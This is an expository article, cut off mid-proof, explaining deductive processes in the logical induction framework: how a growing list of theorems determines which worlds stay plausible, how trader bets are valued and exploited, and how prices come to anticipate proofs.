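# Deductive processes in logical induction

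## What a deductive process is, and the problem it was made for

A deductive process is a list of mathematical sentences that grows day by day. In the usual reading, the list on a given day holds every theorem that someone has proved by then. The notion is part of logical induction, a theory that Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues set out in *Logical Induction* (2016). The theory is about how a reasoner with limited time to think should assign probabilities to mathematical statements. The list supplies the facts used to judge those probabilities.

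### Doubt about things that follow from what one knows

*Logical uncertainty* is uncertainty about what follows from things you already know. For example, suppose you know that a computer program computes the 87,653rd digit of π and reports whether it is odd or even. You have all the information you need to work out the output, but you may still not know what it is. Garrabrant and colleagues contrast this with a program whose input depends on a coin toss you didn't see. In that case, thinking harder won't help, and you have to look at the coin.

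Probability theory can represent uncertainty about the coin, but not about the digit. Let φ be the sentence "the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7", and suppose φ is true. Then φ follows from ordinary arithmetic, so "1+1=2" implies φ. By the laws of probability, if A implies B, then Pr(A) ≤ Pr(B), so anyone who obeys them must be at least as sure of φ as of 1+1=2. (If φ is false, the same goes for its negation.) This holds even if nobody has calculated the digit. The requirement to believe every consequence of one's beliefs at least as firmly as the beliefs themselves is called *logical omniscience*.

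A reasoner whose probabilities are "coherent", meaning that they obey the laws of probability, can't doubt anything that follows from axioms it is certain of. This is a consequence of a theorem that Yuan (2016), in *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction*, credits to the logician Haim Gaifman. If each axiom has probability 1, the probabilities of all the other sentences are coherent exactly when they come from a probability distribution over the models of the axioms, a model being a mathematical structure in which all the axioms hold. The probability of a sentence is then the chance that it holds in a model drawn at random from that distribution. A theorem holds in every model, so it gets probability 1 however long its proof is. A coherent reasoner can be unsure only of sentences that the axioms neither prove nor refute, and the axioms settle every digit of π. Yet Yuan gives each possible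 value of the 10^100th digit a probability of about 1/10, as most people would, and it is hard to see what else a sensible person should do.

The standard defence of the laws is the Dutch book argument. A Dutch book is a set of bets that the reasoner considers individually fair but that together lose money however things turn out. Coherent probabilities rule out Dutch books. As Garrabrant and colleagues note, the philosopher Ellery Eells pointed out in 1990 that requiring this immunity is too strict, because a bookie needs only one logical fact that the reasoner lacks. Someone who has computed the digit can take money from someone who hasn't, and that seems a poor reason to call the loser irrational.

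The problem was known long before 2016. I. J. Good recognised it in 1950 and proposed a weaker kind of coherence for limited reasoners. In 1964, Gaifman described the state that a reasoner with unlimited time ought to reach. Ian Hacking suggested in 1967 that the rule Pr(A) ≤ Pr(B) should apply only once somebody has proved that A implies B. In 2012, Abram Demski gave a computable procedure whose probabilities become coherent in the limit.

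These proposals didn't settle which probabilities a reasoner should hold before the proof arrives. Hacking's relaxation allows a reasoner to doubt φ, but doesn't determine whether φ should get a probability of 1/10 or 9/10. Requiring good behaviour in the limit doesn't settle this either. Garrabrant and colleagues give the example of a slow program and two claims about it, that it outputs 0 on input 7 and that it outputs 1 on input 7. A reasoner could put 100% on both claims until the program finishes, then correct itself, and its probabilities would still be correct in the limit. A reasoner can easily be right about every theorem eventually. It can give every sentence probability 0, search through all possible proofs, and switch a sentence to 1 when it finds a proof, but it would never have a useful opinion about an open question.

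In *History of the Development of Logical Induction*, Garrabrant recalls a conversation in August 2014 about giving probability 1/10 to the claim that a sufficiently late digit of π is 0. A more precise version of the problem, the "Benford test", followed soon afterwards. It uses the leading digit of the nth value of the Ackermann function, which grows so fast that no quick program seems able to find that digit. An algorithm passes the test if its probability that the digit is 1 converges to log₁₀ 2, about 30%, as n grows. By March 2015 Garrabrant had an algorithm that passed, though it was "really hacky and ugly".

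A second goal was for a reasoner to notice logical relationships, such as the fact that the two claims about the slow program exclude each other. Co-author Nate Soares wrote in *New paper* (2016), an announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where the authors worked, that either goal was fairly easy to reach alone, but the simple algorithms for one seemed incompatible with those for the other. Logical induction came from the attempt to achieve both. Its authors hoped that a sound theory of limited reasoning would help others build reliable AI systems.

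### Sentences, prices and bets

Logical induction starts from a fixed formal language with the usual connectives "not", "and", "or" and "implies". A *sentence* is a statement in that language. A *theory*, written Γ, is a set of axioms used to prove sentences. The running example is Peano arithmetic (PA), the standard axioms for the whole numbers.

The reasoner has to write its beliefs down to keep what it already knows apart from what it could work out. Garrabrant and colleagues give the example that everyone knows "1+1 is even" is true, but you have to stop and count to tell whether a written-out sum of a dozen or more ones is even. They picture someone filling in an enormous spreadsheet, with a row for every sentence, a new column every day, and a number between 0 and 1 in each cell.

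"Logical Induction" treats the reasoner's probabilities as prices. A share in a sentence φ is worth $1 if φ is true and nothing if φ is false, so a price of 0.75 means that the reasoner will buy or sell shares in φ at 75 cents. A *market* is a computable sequence of price lists, one for each day.

A *trader* is a rule that produces buy and sell orders each day based on the prices so far. For instance, the order 3φ − 2ψ buys three shares of φ and sells two of ψ. If φ costs 40 cents and ψ costs 30, the order costs 60 cents. The size of each order must vary continuously with the prices, so a trader can't follow a rule like "buy below 50 cents, sell at 50 or above" and has to shift gradually from buying to selling. The *logical induction criterion* requires, roughly, that no trader that runs in polynomial time can make unlimited gains from the market at limited risk.

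A bet on a horse pays out after the race, but no scheduled event settles a bet on Goldbach's conjecture, the claim that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. A share in a sentence φ has no definite value until something establishes whether φ is true. The deductive process eventually does this for at least some sentences.

### The definition

Write S for the set of all sentences in the language. Definition 3.2.1 of *Logical Induction* makes a deductive process a computable nested sequence of finite subsets of S:

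D_1 ⊆ D_2 ⊆ D_3 ⊆ …

D_∞ is the union of all these sets, so it contains every sentence that ever gets onto the list. The definition requires only that the sequence of sets be computable and nested, and that each set be finite.

*Computable* means that a single program, given n, prints out D_n, with no limit on its running time. This requirement is much looser than the one on traders, which must compute their strategy for day n in time polynomial in n. Still, no program can list exactly the true sentences of arithmetic, so no deductive process can either. A program can, however, list the theorems of any theory whose axioms a program can list.

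*Nested* means that no sentence is ever removed. A sentence in D_5, for example, is also in D_6 and in every later set.

The set D_n is finite on each day n, so its sentences mention only finitely many basic statements, say k of them. A truth table with 2^k rows is then enough to work out what D_n settles by the rules for the connectives. This computation can be slow, but it always finishes.

The definition doesn't limit how quickly or slowly D_n grows. D_n may be empty for the first million days and stay unchanged for any stretch after that.

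### Worlds, and how the list removes them

*Logical Induction* defines a *world* as any assignment of true or false to every sentence (Definition 3.2.2), and uses worlds to say what a list of theorems settles. A world may be inconsistent, for example by making a true, b true and "a and b" false. Philosophers normally reserve the word for consistent assignments, but the looser usage suits this subject because a limited reasoner can't immediately tell which assignments are consistent.

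Under Definition 3.2.3, a world is *propositionally consistent* if it respects the logical connectives: "a and b" is true in it exactly when a and b are both true, "not a" is true exactly when a is false, and so on. For a set of sentences D, PC(D) is the set of propositionally consistent worlds in which every sentence in D is true. The members of PC(D_n) are the *plausible worlds* on day n.

A toy language with three basic statements, a, b and c, has infinitely many sentences, because the statements can be combined endlessly. But the truth values of a, b and c completely determine a propositionally consistent world, so there are only 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 such worlds.

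| List so far | Plausible worlds that remain | Number |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | every combination of values for a, b and c | 8 |
| "a or b" | all except the two in which a and b are both false | 6 |
| "a or b", "not a" | a false, b true, c either true or false | 2 |

After the second theorem, b is true in every plausible world. It is not on the list, but it follows from the listed theorems by truth table. The list implies nothing about c, so c stays open until a later sentence mentions it.

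In real arithmetic, until D_n contains sentences that rule it out, there are plausible worlds in which the 87,653rd digit of π is both a 7 and an 8, and others in which 1+1=3. This is because these are separate basic statements, and the logical connectives alone don't restrict their truth values. A plausible world is any assignment of truth values that truth tables don't rule out given the sentences listed so far, even if it is mathematically impossible. Because the list only grows, a world that has been ruled out can't become plausible again.

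### When a list belongs to a theory

The definition so far has not mentioned any theory, and the link comes in Definition 3.2.4. A deductive process is *Γ-complete* if

PC(D_∞) = PC(Γ).

The left side is the set of worlds that the entire list does not rule out. The right side is the set of worlds consistent with the axioms Γ. A Γ-complete process therefore eventually rules out every world that contradicts Γ and no others.

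"Complete" can be confusing here because logicians also use it for a theory that proves or refutes every sentence. Gödel showed that PA, if it is consistent, is not complete in that sense, but a deductive process can still be PA-complete. If PA neither proves nor refutes a sentence, a PA-complete process will always leave some worlds in which the sentence is true and some in which it is false.

The condition also doesn't require the list to contain every theorem. A process that only copies out the axioms of Γ, one a day, is Γ-complete, because D_∞ is then Γ itself and the two sides of the condition match. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017), a shorter account, assumes that Γ is the union of the D_n.

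The example that *Logical Induction* treats as standard is more like what one would expect of something called deductive. Let D_n be the set of all theorems of PA that have a proof of at most n characters. This meets the definition:

- It is finite, since a finite alphabet allows only finitely many strings of n characters or fewer.
- It is nested, since a proof that fits into n characters also fits into n + 1.
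- It is computable, since a program can write out every string of the right length and check mechanically which ones are valid proofs.

Every theorem of PA has a proof of some finite length, so every theorem eventually appears on the list, and the process is PA-complete. One can think of the reasoner as a person who, on day n, knows every theorem with a proof of up to n characters and is uncertain about the rest.

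A "day" is only a label for a step, and the steps soon become enormous. An alphabet of 50 symbols gives about 10^34 strings of length 20, and few proofs are that short. The number of strings multiplies by 50 each day after that. The process therefore takes a very long time to reach theorems with long proofs, so it matters that a good market can learn to price many of them correctly beforehand.

### Why the axioms of logic have to be on the list

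There is a catch in this example, which the authors deal with in a footnote. PA is a first-order theory, meaning that its sentences can say "for every x" and "there is an x". Propositional consistency only understands "and", "or", "not" and their relatives. When it meets a sentence that begins with a quantifier, it treats the whole of it as one sealed unit, a "prime" sentence, and can't look inside. ("For every x" counts as shorthand for "there is no x such that not", so the sealed unit is the "there is" part.)

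The sentence "for every x, x + 0 = x" implies "5 + 0 = 5", but a truth table doesn't show this, because the two appear in it as unrelated statements, like a and b above. A world where the first is true and the second is false is therefore propositionally consistent.

Adding the sentence "if for every x, x + 0 = x, then 5 + 0 = 5" to the list supplies the missing connection. This sentence is an instance of the axiom of specialization. Truth tables cover "if … then", so once the conditional is in D_n, it rules out the worlds where "for every x, x + 0 = x" is true and "5 + 0 = 5" is false. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore require the list to include the axioms of first-order logic, specialization and distribution, as theorems. Distribution is the principle that if P implies Q for every x, and P holds for every x, then Q holds for every x.

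Listing "5 + 0 = 5" itself, which is a theorem of PA, would fix this particular case. It would not help with a general claim that nobody has proved or that PA cannot decide. The list may never contain such a claim or its instances, and then only the conditional prevents a plausible world from making the claim true and one of its instances false.

### A "rather barren" notion of deduction

The papers offer two pictures of a deductive process. In one, it is a community of mathematicians who submit machine-checked proofs to an official database. In the other, from the 2017 paper, it is a theorem prover working through the consequences of a trusted theory. Both pictures help with intuition, but they include things that a deductive process doesn't have.

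A deductive process contains no proofs or rules of inference. In the PA example, the length of a proof determines *when* a theorem appears, but only the theorem goes on the list. A theorem prover derives sentences from other sentences, and its output, sorted by day, can serve as a deductive process. The same list would also qualify if it came from a program that had simply stored it. Whether the mathematicians' database qualifies depends on whether some program could in principle produce the same sequence of entries, regardless of how the mathematicians arrived at them.

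A deductive process adds to a theory a schedule for when each theorem is proved. A theory such as PA is only a set of axioms and doesn't include a schedule, so many different processes are PA-complete. They can differ in how fast they prove the theorems and in what order.

Finally, the list is separate from the reasoner's beliefs, which are the market prices. Prices come in degrees and cover every sentence, while the list holds a few sentences and attaches no numbers to them. The market need not price φ at 1 on the day φ enters D_n. But a market that keeps the price too low forever is ruled out, because traders can keep buying cheap shares in a proven theorem.

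Garrabrant and colleagues call the definition "a rather barren notion of 'deduction'". In their example, every prime sentence of arithmetic is given a number, and a program lists the theorems of PA for their algorithm in terms of those numbers. The algorithm receives only statements such as "number 92305 or number 19666 is true", "numbers 50105 and 68386 are both true" and "number 8517 is false", with nothing to indicate that they are about arithmetic. They show that the algorithm still arrives at accurate beliefs about arithmetic. If it receives the theorems of ZFC, the usual axioms of set theory, it does the same for sets. They compare this with Ray Solomonoff's theory of prediction from the 1960s, in which the predictor sees only a string of 0s and 1s and has to work out what is producing it.

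The stream is only a list of numbers, but the algorithm also draws on every trading rule that a program can carry out in polynomial time. Some of those rules treat number 8517 just as a person who could read it would. Any understanding of arithmetic that the prices come to show enters through the rules that make money, and the list only determines which rules those are.

The definition is also very general because it requires so little. The construction needs only a set of basic statements that can be true or false, and a process that asserts combinations of them over time. "Logical Induction" notes that the statements could just as well be about the pixels of a webcam image. One could even use some of them for the webcam and the rest for arithmetic, and the same market would learn about both.

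## How the list of theorems decides what a bet is worth

A trading rule makes money when its shares are worth more than they cost, and the deductive process determines what they are worth. On day n, a trader's holdings have a value in each plausible world, meaning each truth assignment that the list of theorems has not yet ruled out. That value is the trader's cash plus the value of its shares, where a share in φ is worth $1 if φ is true in that world and nothing if φ is false. The total usually differs from world to world, so the holdings have a range of values.

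Garrabrant and colleagues give a sample order from a trader with a basic grasp of arithmetic. The market prices "1+1=2" at 90 cents, "1+1≠2" at 5 cents and Goldbach's conjecture at 98 cents. The trader buys four shares in "1+1=2", sells three in "1+1≠2" and sells one in Goldbach's conjecture, at a net cost of $2.47. (A trader can sell shares it doesn't own, and then owes $1 a share if the sentence is true.) If we read "1+1≠2" as "not 1+1=2", the holdings have four possible values:

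| | Goldbach's conjecture true | Goldbach's conjecture false |
|---|---|---|
| "1+1=2" true | +$0.53 | +$1.53 |
| "1+1=2" false | −$6.47 | −$5.47 |

While the list is empty, all four cases are plausible, and the trader could be down by as much as $6.47. Once "1+1=2" is on the list, the bottom row disappears. The trader is then at least 53 cents ahead, whether Goldbach's conjecture is true or false.

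The list never loses a sentence, so the plausible worlds on any day are a subset of those on the day before. Removing worlds can't lower the minimum value of a fixed set of holdings or raise the maximum. So if a trader stops trading and keeps what it has, the guaranteed value of its holdings never falls and their best possible value never rises. If sentences could leave the list, the loss of $6.47 might become plausible again.

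### Exploitation

Write T_i(P) for the trade that a trader T makes on day i at the prices of the market P, including the cash it pays or receives. Write W(…) for the value of a set of holdings in the world W. By Definition 3.5.1 of *Logical Induction*, T *exploits* P relative to the deductive process D if the set

{ W(T_1(P) + … + T_n(P)) : n ≥ 1 and W ∈ PC(D_n) }

has a lower bound but no upper bound. The set collects every value that the trader's net worth has had, on any day, in any world that was plausible on that day. A trader exploits the market if there is some limit to the losses in this collection and no limit to the gains.

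Suppose a market always prices "1+1=2" at 50 cents, a trader buys one share every day, and the sentence is added to the list of theorems on day 10.

| Day | Spent so far | Lowest plausible net worth | Highest plausible net worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.50 | −$0.50 | +$0.50 |
| 9 | $4.50 | −$4.50 | +$4.50 |
| 10 | $5.00 | +$5.00 | +$5.00 |
| 11 | $5.50 | +$5.50 | +$5.50 |
| 100 | $50.00 | +$50.00 | +$50.00 |

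On day 9, the trader has still lost $4.50 in some plausible worlds. On day 10, it owns ten shares worth $1 each, for which it paid $5 in total, and it gains another 50 cents every day after that. Its losses never exceed $4.50 and its gains have no limit, so it exploits the market.

A later proof would have meant a larger risk. If the sentence had been listed on day 1,000, the trader could have been down $499.50 the day before, but that loss is finite and the trader would still exploit the market. If the list never settled the sentence, the possible loss would grow by 50 cents a day forever, and the same purchases would not count as exploitation.

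The lower bound also excludes some traders that profit from every deal. Garrabrant and colleagues describe one that buys 10 shares and sells them at a higher price, then does the same with 100 shares, then 1,000, and so on. Each batch makes money, but the trader risks a larger loss each time before it sells, so its plausible losses have no limit.

A trader can exploit a market through gains that no theorem ever confirms, as long as its possible losses stay limited. In a draft from August 2016, Garrabrant and colleagues consider a trader that pays 25 cents for a share in a sentence that the axioms neither prove nor refute. The trader will always be 75 cents up in some plausible worlds and 25 cents down in others, and both figures go into the collection.

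### Bets that never pay out

For a sentence φ such as "1+1=2", we can picture a bookmaker who pays $1 for each share in φ on the day φ appears on the list. The definition also rewards some bets that this picture leaves out.

Suppose PA can prove "φ or ψ" but can't prove φ or ψ alone. (For example, φ might be a sentence that PA can't settle, and ψ a reworded denial of φ.) A trader buys ten shares of φ at 20 cents and ten of ψ at 30 cents, spending $5. At first there are plausible worlds in which both sentences are false and the trader has lost the whole $5. Once "φ or ψ" is on the list, at least one of them is true in every plausible world, so the shares are worth at least $10 and the trader is at least $5 ahead. Although the bookmaker would never pay out on either sentence, the trader could exploit the market by repeating the purchase if it kept offering those prices.

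If shares had value only once someone proved the sentence, their prices would predict provability instead of truth (Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh, 2024, *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable*). A share in a sentence known to be unprovable would be worthless, and so would a share in its negation if that were unprovable too. Valuing shares by plausible worlds lets both have a price above zero, and makes a share in φ plus a share in "not φ" worth exactly $1.

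That last fact doesn't depend on the list, because the rule for "not" holds in every plausible world. Even with an empty list, if a market always priced both φ and "not φ" at 40 cents, a trader could buy one of each every day and gain 20 cents each time. The list is needed for connections that truth tables can't show, such as the one between φ and its reworded denial.

Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh show that no computable rule gives every sentence of arithmetic a running value that approaches 1 if the sentence is true and 0 if it is false, regardless of what a theory proves. They propose treating bets as moves in a game. The holder of a bet on "there is an x with property F" may choose a finite set of numbers and exchange the bet for one that some number in the set has the property. With "for every x", the opponent chooses the numbers. The exchanges continue until a calculation can check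 the remaining claim. This scheme needs no list of theorems, but it gives up the usual guarantee of a prediction market, that traders have reason to push a price towards the probability they believe in.

### The logical induction criterion

A market satisfies the *logical induction criterion* relative to a deductive process D if no efficiently computable (polynomial-time) trader exploits it relative to D. The market is then a *logical inductor over D*. Garrabrant and colleagues (2017) say this particular time limit isn't crucial. A tighter limit would give a cruder market that takes less time to compute.

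The criterion allows any finite amount of error. Suppose a market prices "1+1=2" at 50 cents for a million days and at $1 from then on. A trader that buys one share a day makes $500,000 and then nothing more, so it doesn't exploit the market.

A trader receives the day and the prices so far as input, but not the list of theorems. To act on whether φ has been proved yet, it has to work that out within its own time limit or rely on the prices. The deductive process affects the trader only by determining which of its bets are good.

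The deductive process determines what bets are worth, and Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh object that nothing in the framework explains why we should trust it. The theory behind the list of theorems comes from outside the market. They would prefer an account in which we trust a formal theory because it makes a lot of money on the market. The logical induction criterion can't provide one, because we need the list to work out which traders have made money.

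### Why orders have to change gradually with the price

Prices depend on what traders do, and traders respond to prices, so a market can end up with no workable price. Garrabrant and colleagues illustrate this with a sentence χ that is true exactly when its own price is below 50 cents. A trader that buys χ below 50 cents and sells it at 50 cents or above would trade at every price and be right each time.

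A trader's orders must vary continuously with the prices, which rules out this strategy. A trader that buys χ at one price and sells it at another must therefore do neither at some price in between. In effect, it can respond to prices only with limited precision.

Vovk, Takemura and Shafer (2005), in *Defensive Forecasting*, prove the basic result for a single yes-or-no event. A gambler announces how many shares it will buy at each possible price, as a continuous function, and a forecaster can then choose a price at which the gambler can't gain, however the event turns out. If the function is zero at some price, the forecaster chooses that price. If the gambler would buy at every price, the forecaster chooses $1, and if it would sell at every price, the forecaster chooses $0. For instance, a gambler that orders 10 × (0.6 − price) shares buys six at $0, sells four at $1 and makes no bet at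 60 cents, so the forecaster chooses 60 cents.

A logical inductor has to do this for many sentences at once, against every efficiently computable trader. Garrabrant and colleagues build one from three subroutines called Budgeter, TradingFirm and MarketMaker.

### Budgeter: where the list enters the algorithm

Budgeter takes a trader and a budget of b dollars and produces a copy of the trader that can never lose more than b. Let H(W) be the value in world W of everything the original trader bought and sold before today, and let L(W) be what today's order would lose in W. Budgeter multiplies the order by the smallest value of

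1 / max(1, L(W) / (b + H(W)))

over all worlds W in PC(D_n). The quantity b + H(W) is the money the trader has left in W. If the order would lose no more than that in any plausible world, the factor is 1 and the order goes through unchanged. Otherwise Budgeter shrinks it until the trader can cover the loss in the worst plausible world.

Suppose a trader with a budget of $1 places a first order for four shares of φ at 50 cents each. If the list hasn't yet settled φ, then φ is false in some plausible worlds, and the order loses $2 in those worlds. The factor is therefore 1/2, and the trader gets two shares. If φ is already on the list, it is true in every plausible world, so the order can't lose money and the trader gets all four shares.

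A stricter rule also permanently stops a copy from trading if, on some earlier day, the original trader could have been down by b dollars or more with its orders at full size. The trader that ordered four shares before the proof could have lost $2, so its copy with a $1 budget stops trading from the next day onwards, even if the proof arrives that morning. A copy with a $3 budget keeps trading.

Budgeter only has to check worlds that are plausible today. Every world that is plausible later is also plausible today, so holdings that are within budget today can't go over it when new theorems arrive. The check is also finite, because D_n and each order involve only finitely many sentences.

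Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh's version of the algorithm cancels an order that exceeds the trader's budget instead of scaling it down. They say that this makes no difference, which seems right for traders that always stay within budget, but it looks like a problem for traders that don't. A trader with $1 that orders four shares at any price would get all four at 25 cents and none at 26. If another trader always sells one share, demand exceeds supply by three shares at prices up to 25 cents and falls short by one above that, so no price balances the two. Under the original rule, the order shrinks smoothly as the price rises, and a balancing price exists.

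### TradingFirm: one trader standing for all of them

TradingFirm combines all the efficiently computable traders into one. It lists every pairing of a program with a polynomial time limit and treats each pairing as a trader. The kth trader on the list joins on day k. From then on, the firm runs that trader's program each day for the time allowed, and if the program doesn't output a valid strategy, the trader makes no trade. The firm keeps one copy of the trader for each whole-dollar budget b and multiplies that copy's orders by 2^(−k−b).

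With these weights, a copy with budget b can cost the firm at most b × 2^(−k−b) dollars, which adds up to $2 over all k and b. Without the budgets, one trader's unlimited losses could cancel out another's unlimited gains.

Suppose some trader exploits the market. Its losses have a limit, so a copy with a large enough budget makes the same trades and exploits the market too. That copy's gains are unlimited. The firm receives a fixed fraction of them and loses at most $2 in total on all the other copies, so it also exploits the market. Protecting a market against this firm therefore protects it against every efficiently computable trader.

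### MarketMaker: prices that are safe in every world

MarketMaker receives the firm's strategy for the day and looks for prices at which the firm can gain almost nothing. A trial list of prices can be adjusted by adding to each price the number of shares the firm would buy at those prices, or subtracting the number it would sell, and keeping the result between 0 and 1. The firm's orders vary continuously with the prices, so the adjustment does too, and Brouwer's fixed point theorem guarantees that it leaves some list of prices unchanged. In such a list, every sentence the firm buys costs $1 and every sentence it sells costs nothing, so neither kind of trade can make a profit.

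The exact solution may involve irrational numbers, so MarketMaker searches through lists of rational prices until it finds one at which the firm would gain at most 2^(−n) dollars on day n in every world. These worlds include those that the list of theorems has ruled out and those that break the rules for "and" and "not". The firm gains less than $1 in total, so it doesn't exploit the market, and neither does any efficiently computable trader.

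In the final version, the deductive process's list of theorems affects only Budgeter. MarketMaker does not use it, because the search for prices limits a trader's gains in every world. In the August 2016 draft, the search limited gains only in plausible worlds, so it depended on the list too.

*Logical Induction* proves in Theorem 3.6.1 that, for any deductive process, some computable sequence of price lists satisfies the logical induction criterion relative to that process. Each list gives a price above zero to only finitely many sentences, so one could write it down in full. The theorem implies that any theory whose axioms a program can list has a computable logical inductor.

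The protection still allows traders large gains. The firm never gains more than $1, and the other copies can't cost it more than $2, so a copy of the kth trader with a budget of b dollars can gain at most 3 × 2^(k+b) dollars. For the tenth trader with a budget of $5, that is $98,304. The limit is finite, as the criterion requires, but it doubles with each successive trader in the sequence.

### How a proof moves a price

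A proof of φ affects its price only by changing how much each trader can afford to bet. The algorithm has no step that looks up φ on the list and sets its price to $1.

For example, suppose a firm has just two traders, each with a budget of $1. One always places an order to buy four shares of φ, and the other always places an order to sell four. These are their first orders, and we ignore the weights and the small error that MarketMaker allows.

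If φ is still open, Budgeter limits both the buyer and the seller. At a price p, the buyer could lose p on each share and the seller could lose 1 − p. At 50 cents, each can afford to trade two shares, so purchases and sales balance and the price is 50 cents.

If φ is already on the list, the buyer can't lose and gets all four shares at any price. The seller loses 1 − p on every share in every plausible world. With only $1 to cover this, it can't sell all four shares unless the price is at least 75 cents. Below that price, the firm would buy more shares than it sells, so MarketMaker has to choose a price of 75 cents or more.

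The seller's losses add up over the following days. At 75 cents, it loses its whole dollar on the first day and drops out. With only the buyer left, MarketMaker has to price φ at $1. If the first price is higher, the seller lasts longer, but it can stay in forever only if its losses total less than $1, which requires the price to approach $1.

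## How prices run ahead of the proofs

In a logical inductor, prices approach $1 for every theorem and $0 for every refuted sentence. Many theorems cost nearly $1 long before they appear on the list of theorems. Garrabrant and colleagues consider this early pricing the main appeal of logical induction.

### Catching up

P_n(φ) is the price of φ on day n. Theorem 4.1.1 of *Logical Induction* states that the price of every sentence φ converges to a limit, P_∞(φ). If it didn't, it would fall below one fixed level and rise above a higher one infinitely often, say 40 cents and 60 cents. A trader could buy a share each time the price fell below 40 cents and sell it once the price passed 60. It would never hold more than one share, so its risk would be limited, and it would make at least 20 cents each time. The profit is in cash, which has the same value in every world, so it doesn't depend on φ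 being proved or disproved.

Theorem 4.1.2 adds that the limiting prices are coherent. By a result of Gaifman's, this only takes three conditions:

- If Γ proves φ, then P_∞(φ) = 1.
- If Γ refutes φ, then P_∞(φ) = 0.
- If Γ proves that φ and ψ aren't both true, then P_∞("φ or ψ") = P_∞(φ) + P_∞(ψ).

A separate trader enforces each condition. Suppose Γ proves φ, but the price of φ settles at 95 cents. After some day s, the price stays below 96 cents and φ is true in every plausible world. A trader that buys one share every day after s gains at least 4 cents a day, forever. Nobody needs to know s, because for every number there is a trader with that number written into its program, and none of these traders can exploit a logical inductor. If Γ refutes φ and the price settles above zero, a trader can profit in the same way by selling shares.

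For the third condition, suppose φ and ψ cost 30 cents each and "φ or ψ" costs 50. A trader sells one share of each for 60 cents in total and buys a share of "φ or ψ" for 50. Once the list shows that φ and ψ can't both be true, the shares cancel out in every plausible world, and the trader keeps 10 cents. It can repeat this trade every day.

The limiting prices therefore form a probability distribution over the worlds consistent with Γ. This constrains the prices even of sentences that Γ neither proves nor disproves. For example, if Γ proves that φ implies ψ, the limiting price of ψ is at least that of φ.

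Being right about theorems in the limit is a small achievement by itself. Garrabrant and colleagues point out that a reasoner can manage it by merely copying the list of theorems, keeping every sentence at 0 until its proof arrives. But this reasoner isn't a logical inductor. If PA can neither prove nor disprove φ, the reasoner prices both φ and "not φ" at 0 forever, so a trader can take a share of each for free every day.

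### Getting ahead

Theorem 4.2.1, called Provability Induction, is about sequences of theorems φ_1, φ_2, φ_3 and so on that a program can write out in polynomial time. The program has to write down the sentences, but it doesn't have to prove them. For every such sequence,

P_n(φ_n) → 1 as n → ∞.

This means that for any margin ε > 0, there is a day N after which the price of the nth sentence on day n is always above 1 − ε. If the sentences are all refutable, their prices approach 0 in the same way.

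Garrabrant and colleagues give the example of a program, prg, whose running time grows very quickly with its input. It always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but Γ can't prove that this holds for every input. Let φ_n be the sentence "prg(n) is 0, 1 or 2". Writing φ_n is quick, since it takes only the program's text and the number n. Γ can prove each φ_n separately, by running prg on n and checking the output, but the proof doesn't appear until day f(n).

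If the proof of φ_n arrives on day f(n) = 2^n, the proof of φ_50 arrives on about day 10^15. Provability Induction implies that, from some point on, the price of φ_n is nearly $1 by day n, which is 2^n − n days before its proof. The theorem holds however fast f grows, so the lead can be arbitrarily long.

Matching the nth sentence with the nth day is arbitrary. A program that can write out φ_1, φ_2, φ_3, … in polynomial time can also write out φ_1, φ_4, φ_9, …, so the price of φ_(n²) on day n approaches $1 too. By Theorem 4.2.3, these prices also stay high while the proofs are pending.

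The prices often don't show which of the three outputs prg will give. "prg(n) = 0", "prg(n) = 1" and "prg(n) = 2" may each be true for only some n, so Provability Induction doesn't apply to them individually. But exactly one of them is true for each n, so by Theorem 4.5.1 their prices on day n add up to nearly $1 for large n. If each cost 40 cents, a trader could sell one share of each for $1.20 and owe exactly $1 when the program finished.

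Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to the mathematicians Srinivasa Ramanujan and G. H. Hardy. Ramanujan produced results, often without proofs, and Hardy checked them rigorously. In the analogy, the sequence of sentences corresponds to Ramanujan's output, the list of theorems to Hardy's slow checking, and the prices to Hardy's beliefs. After enough of Ramanujan's claims have turned out to be true, Hardy starts to trust new ones, even if their proofs are far too long for him to check. The theorem applies only if Ramanujan is always right and a polynomial-time program could carry out his method.

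It is unclear how much of real mathematical intuition fits this description. In the comments under Yuan's article, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, one of the theory's authors, argued that if mathematicians have a mental procedure for making good guesses, a polynomial-time trader could presumably use it, and the prices would have to become at least as accurate as those guesses. Mike Shulman, another commenter, doubted that many of the analogies mathematicians use could be written as precise sequences of matching statements.

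### Why the trader has to wait for proofs

The proof of Provability Induction is by contradiction. If φ_n cost less than 1 − ε on day n for infinitely many n, one could construct a trader that exploits the market.

The obvious trader buys a share of φ_n every time the price is too low. Each share will be worth $1 in the end, so each purchase eventually makes a profit, but the trader may have to wait a long time for the proof. Suppose that φ_n always costs 80 cents on day n and that its proof arrives on day 2^n. After 1,000 days, the trader has spent $800, but only nine of its sentences are on the list, because the tenth proof arrives on day 1,024. If the list is still consistent with all the others being false, the trader is down $791 in some plausible world. Its possible losses keep growing, because it buys shares much faster than the proofs arrive. Exploitation requires a limit on possible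 losses, so this trader doesn't exploit the market.

A more patient trader buys one share, waits for the proof, and only then buys another. At the same prices, and if it could see each proof immediately, it would do this:

| Purchase | Day the proof arrives | Total profit by then |
|---|---|---|
| φ_1 on day 1 | 2 | $0.20 |
| φ_2 on day 2 | 4 | $0.40 |
| φ_4 on day 4 | 16 | $0.60 |
| φ_16 on day 16 | 65,536 | $0.80 |
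| φ_65,536 on day 65,536 | 2^65,536 | $1.00 |

The trader makes its first dollar on a day whose number has 19,729 digits. But it never risks more than 80 cents of its own money, and its profit has no upper limit, so it exploits the market. Garrabrant and colleagues say they chose such traders to keep the proofs simple, and that a cleverer one could profit faster.

The trader in the full proof may buy fractions of a share, because its orders have to vary continuously with the price. On day n it has an allowance of one share, minus whatever it holds in sentences that may still be open. If φ_n costs 1 − ε/2 or more, it buys nothing. If φ_n costs 1 − ε or less, it uses its whole allowance. In between, the order grows steadily as the price falls. The argument then has three steps:

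1. *The trader never stops buying for good.* Suppose its purchases after some day m came to less than half a share in total. The list eventually settles everything it bought up to day m, so its allowance rises above half a share. The next time the price falls below 1 − ε, it buys more than half a share, which contradicts the assumption.
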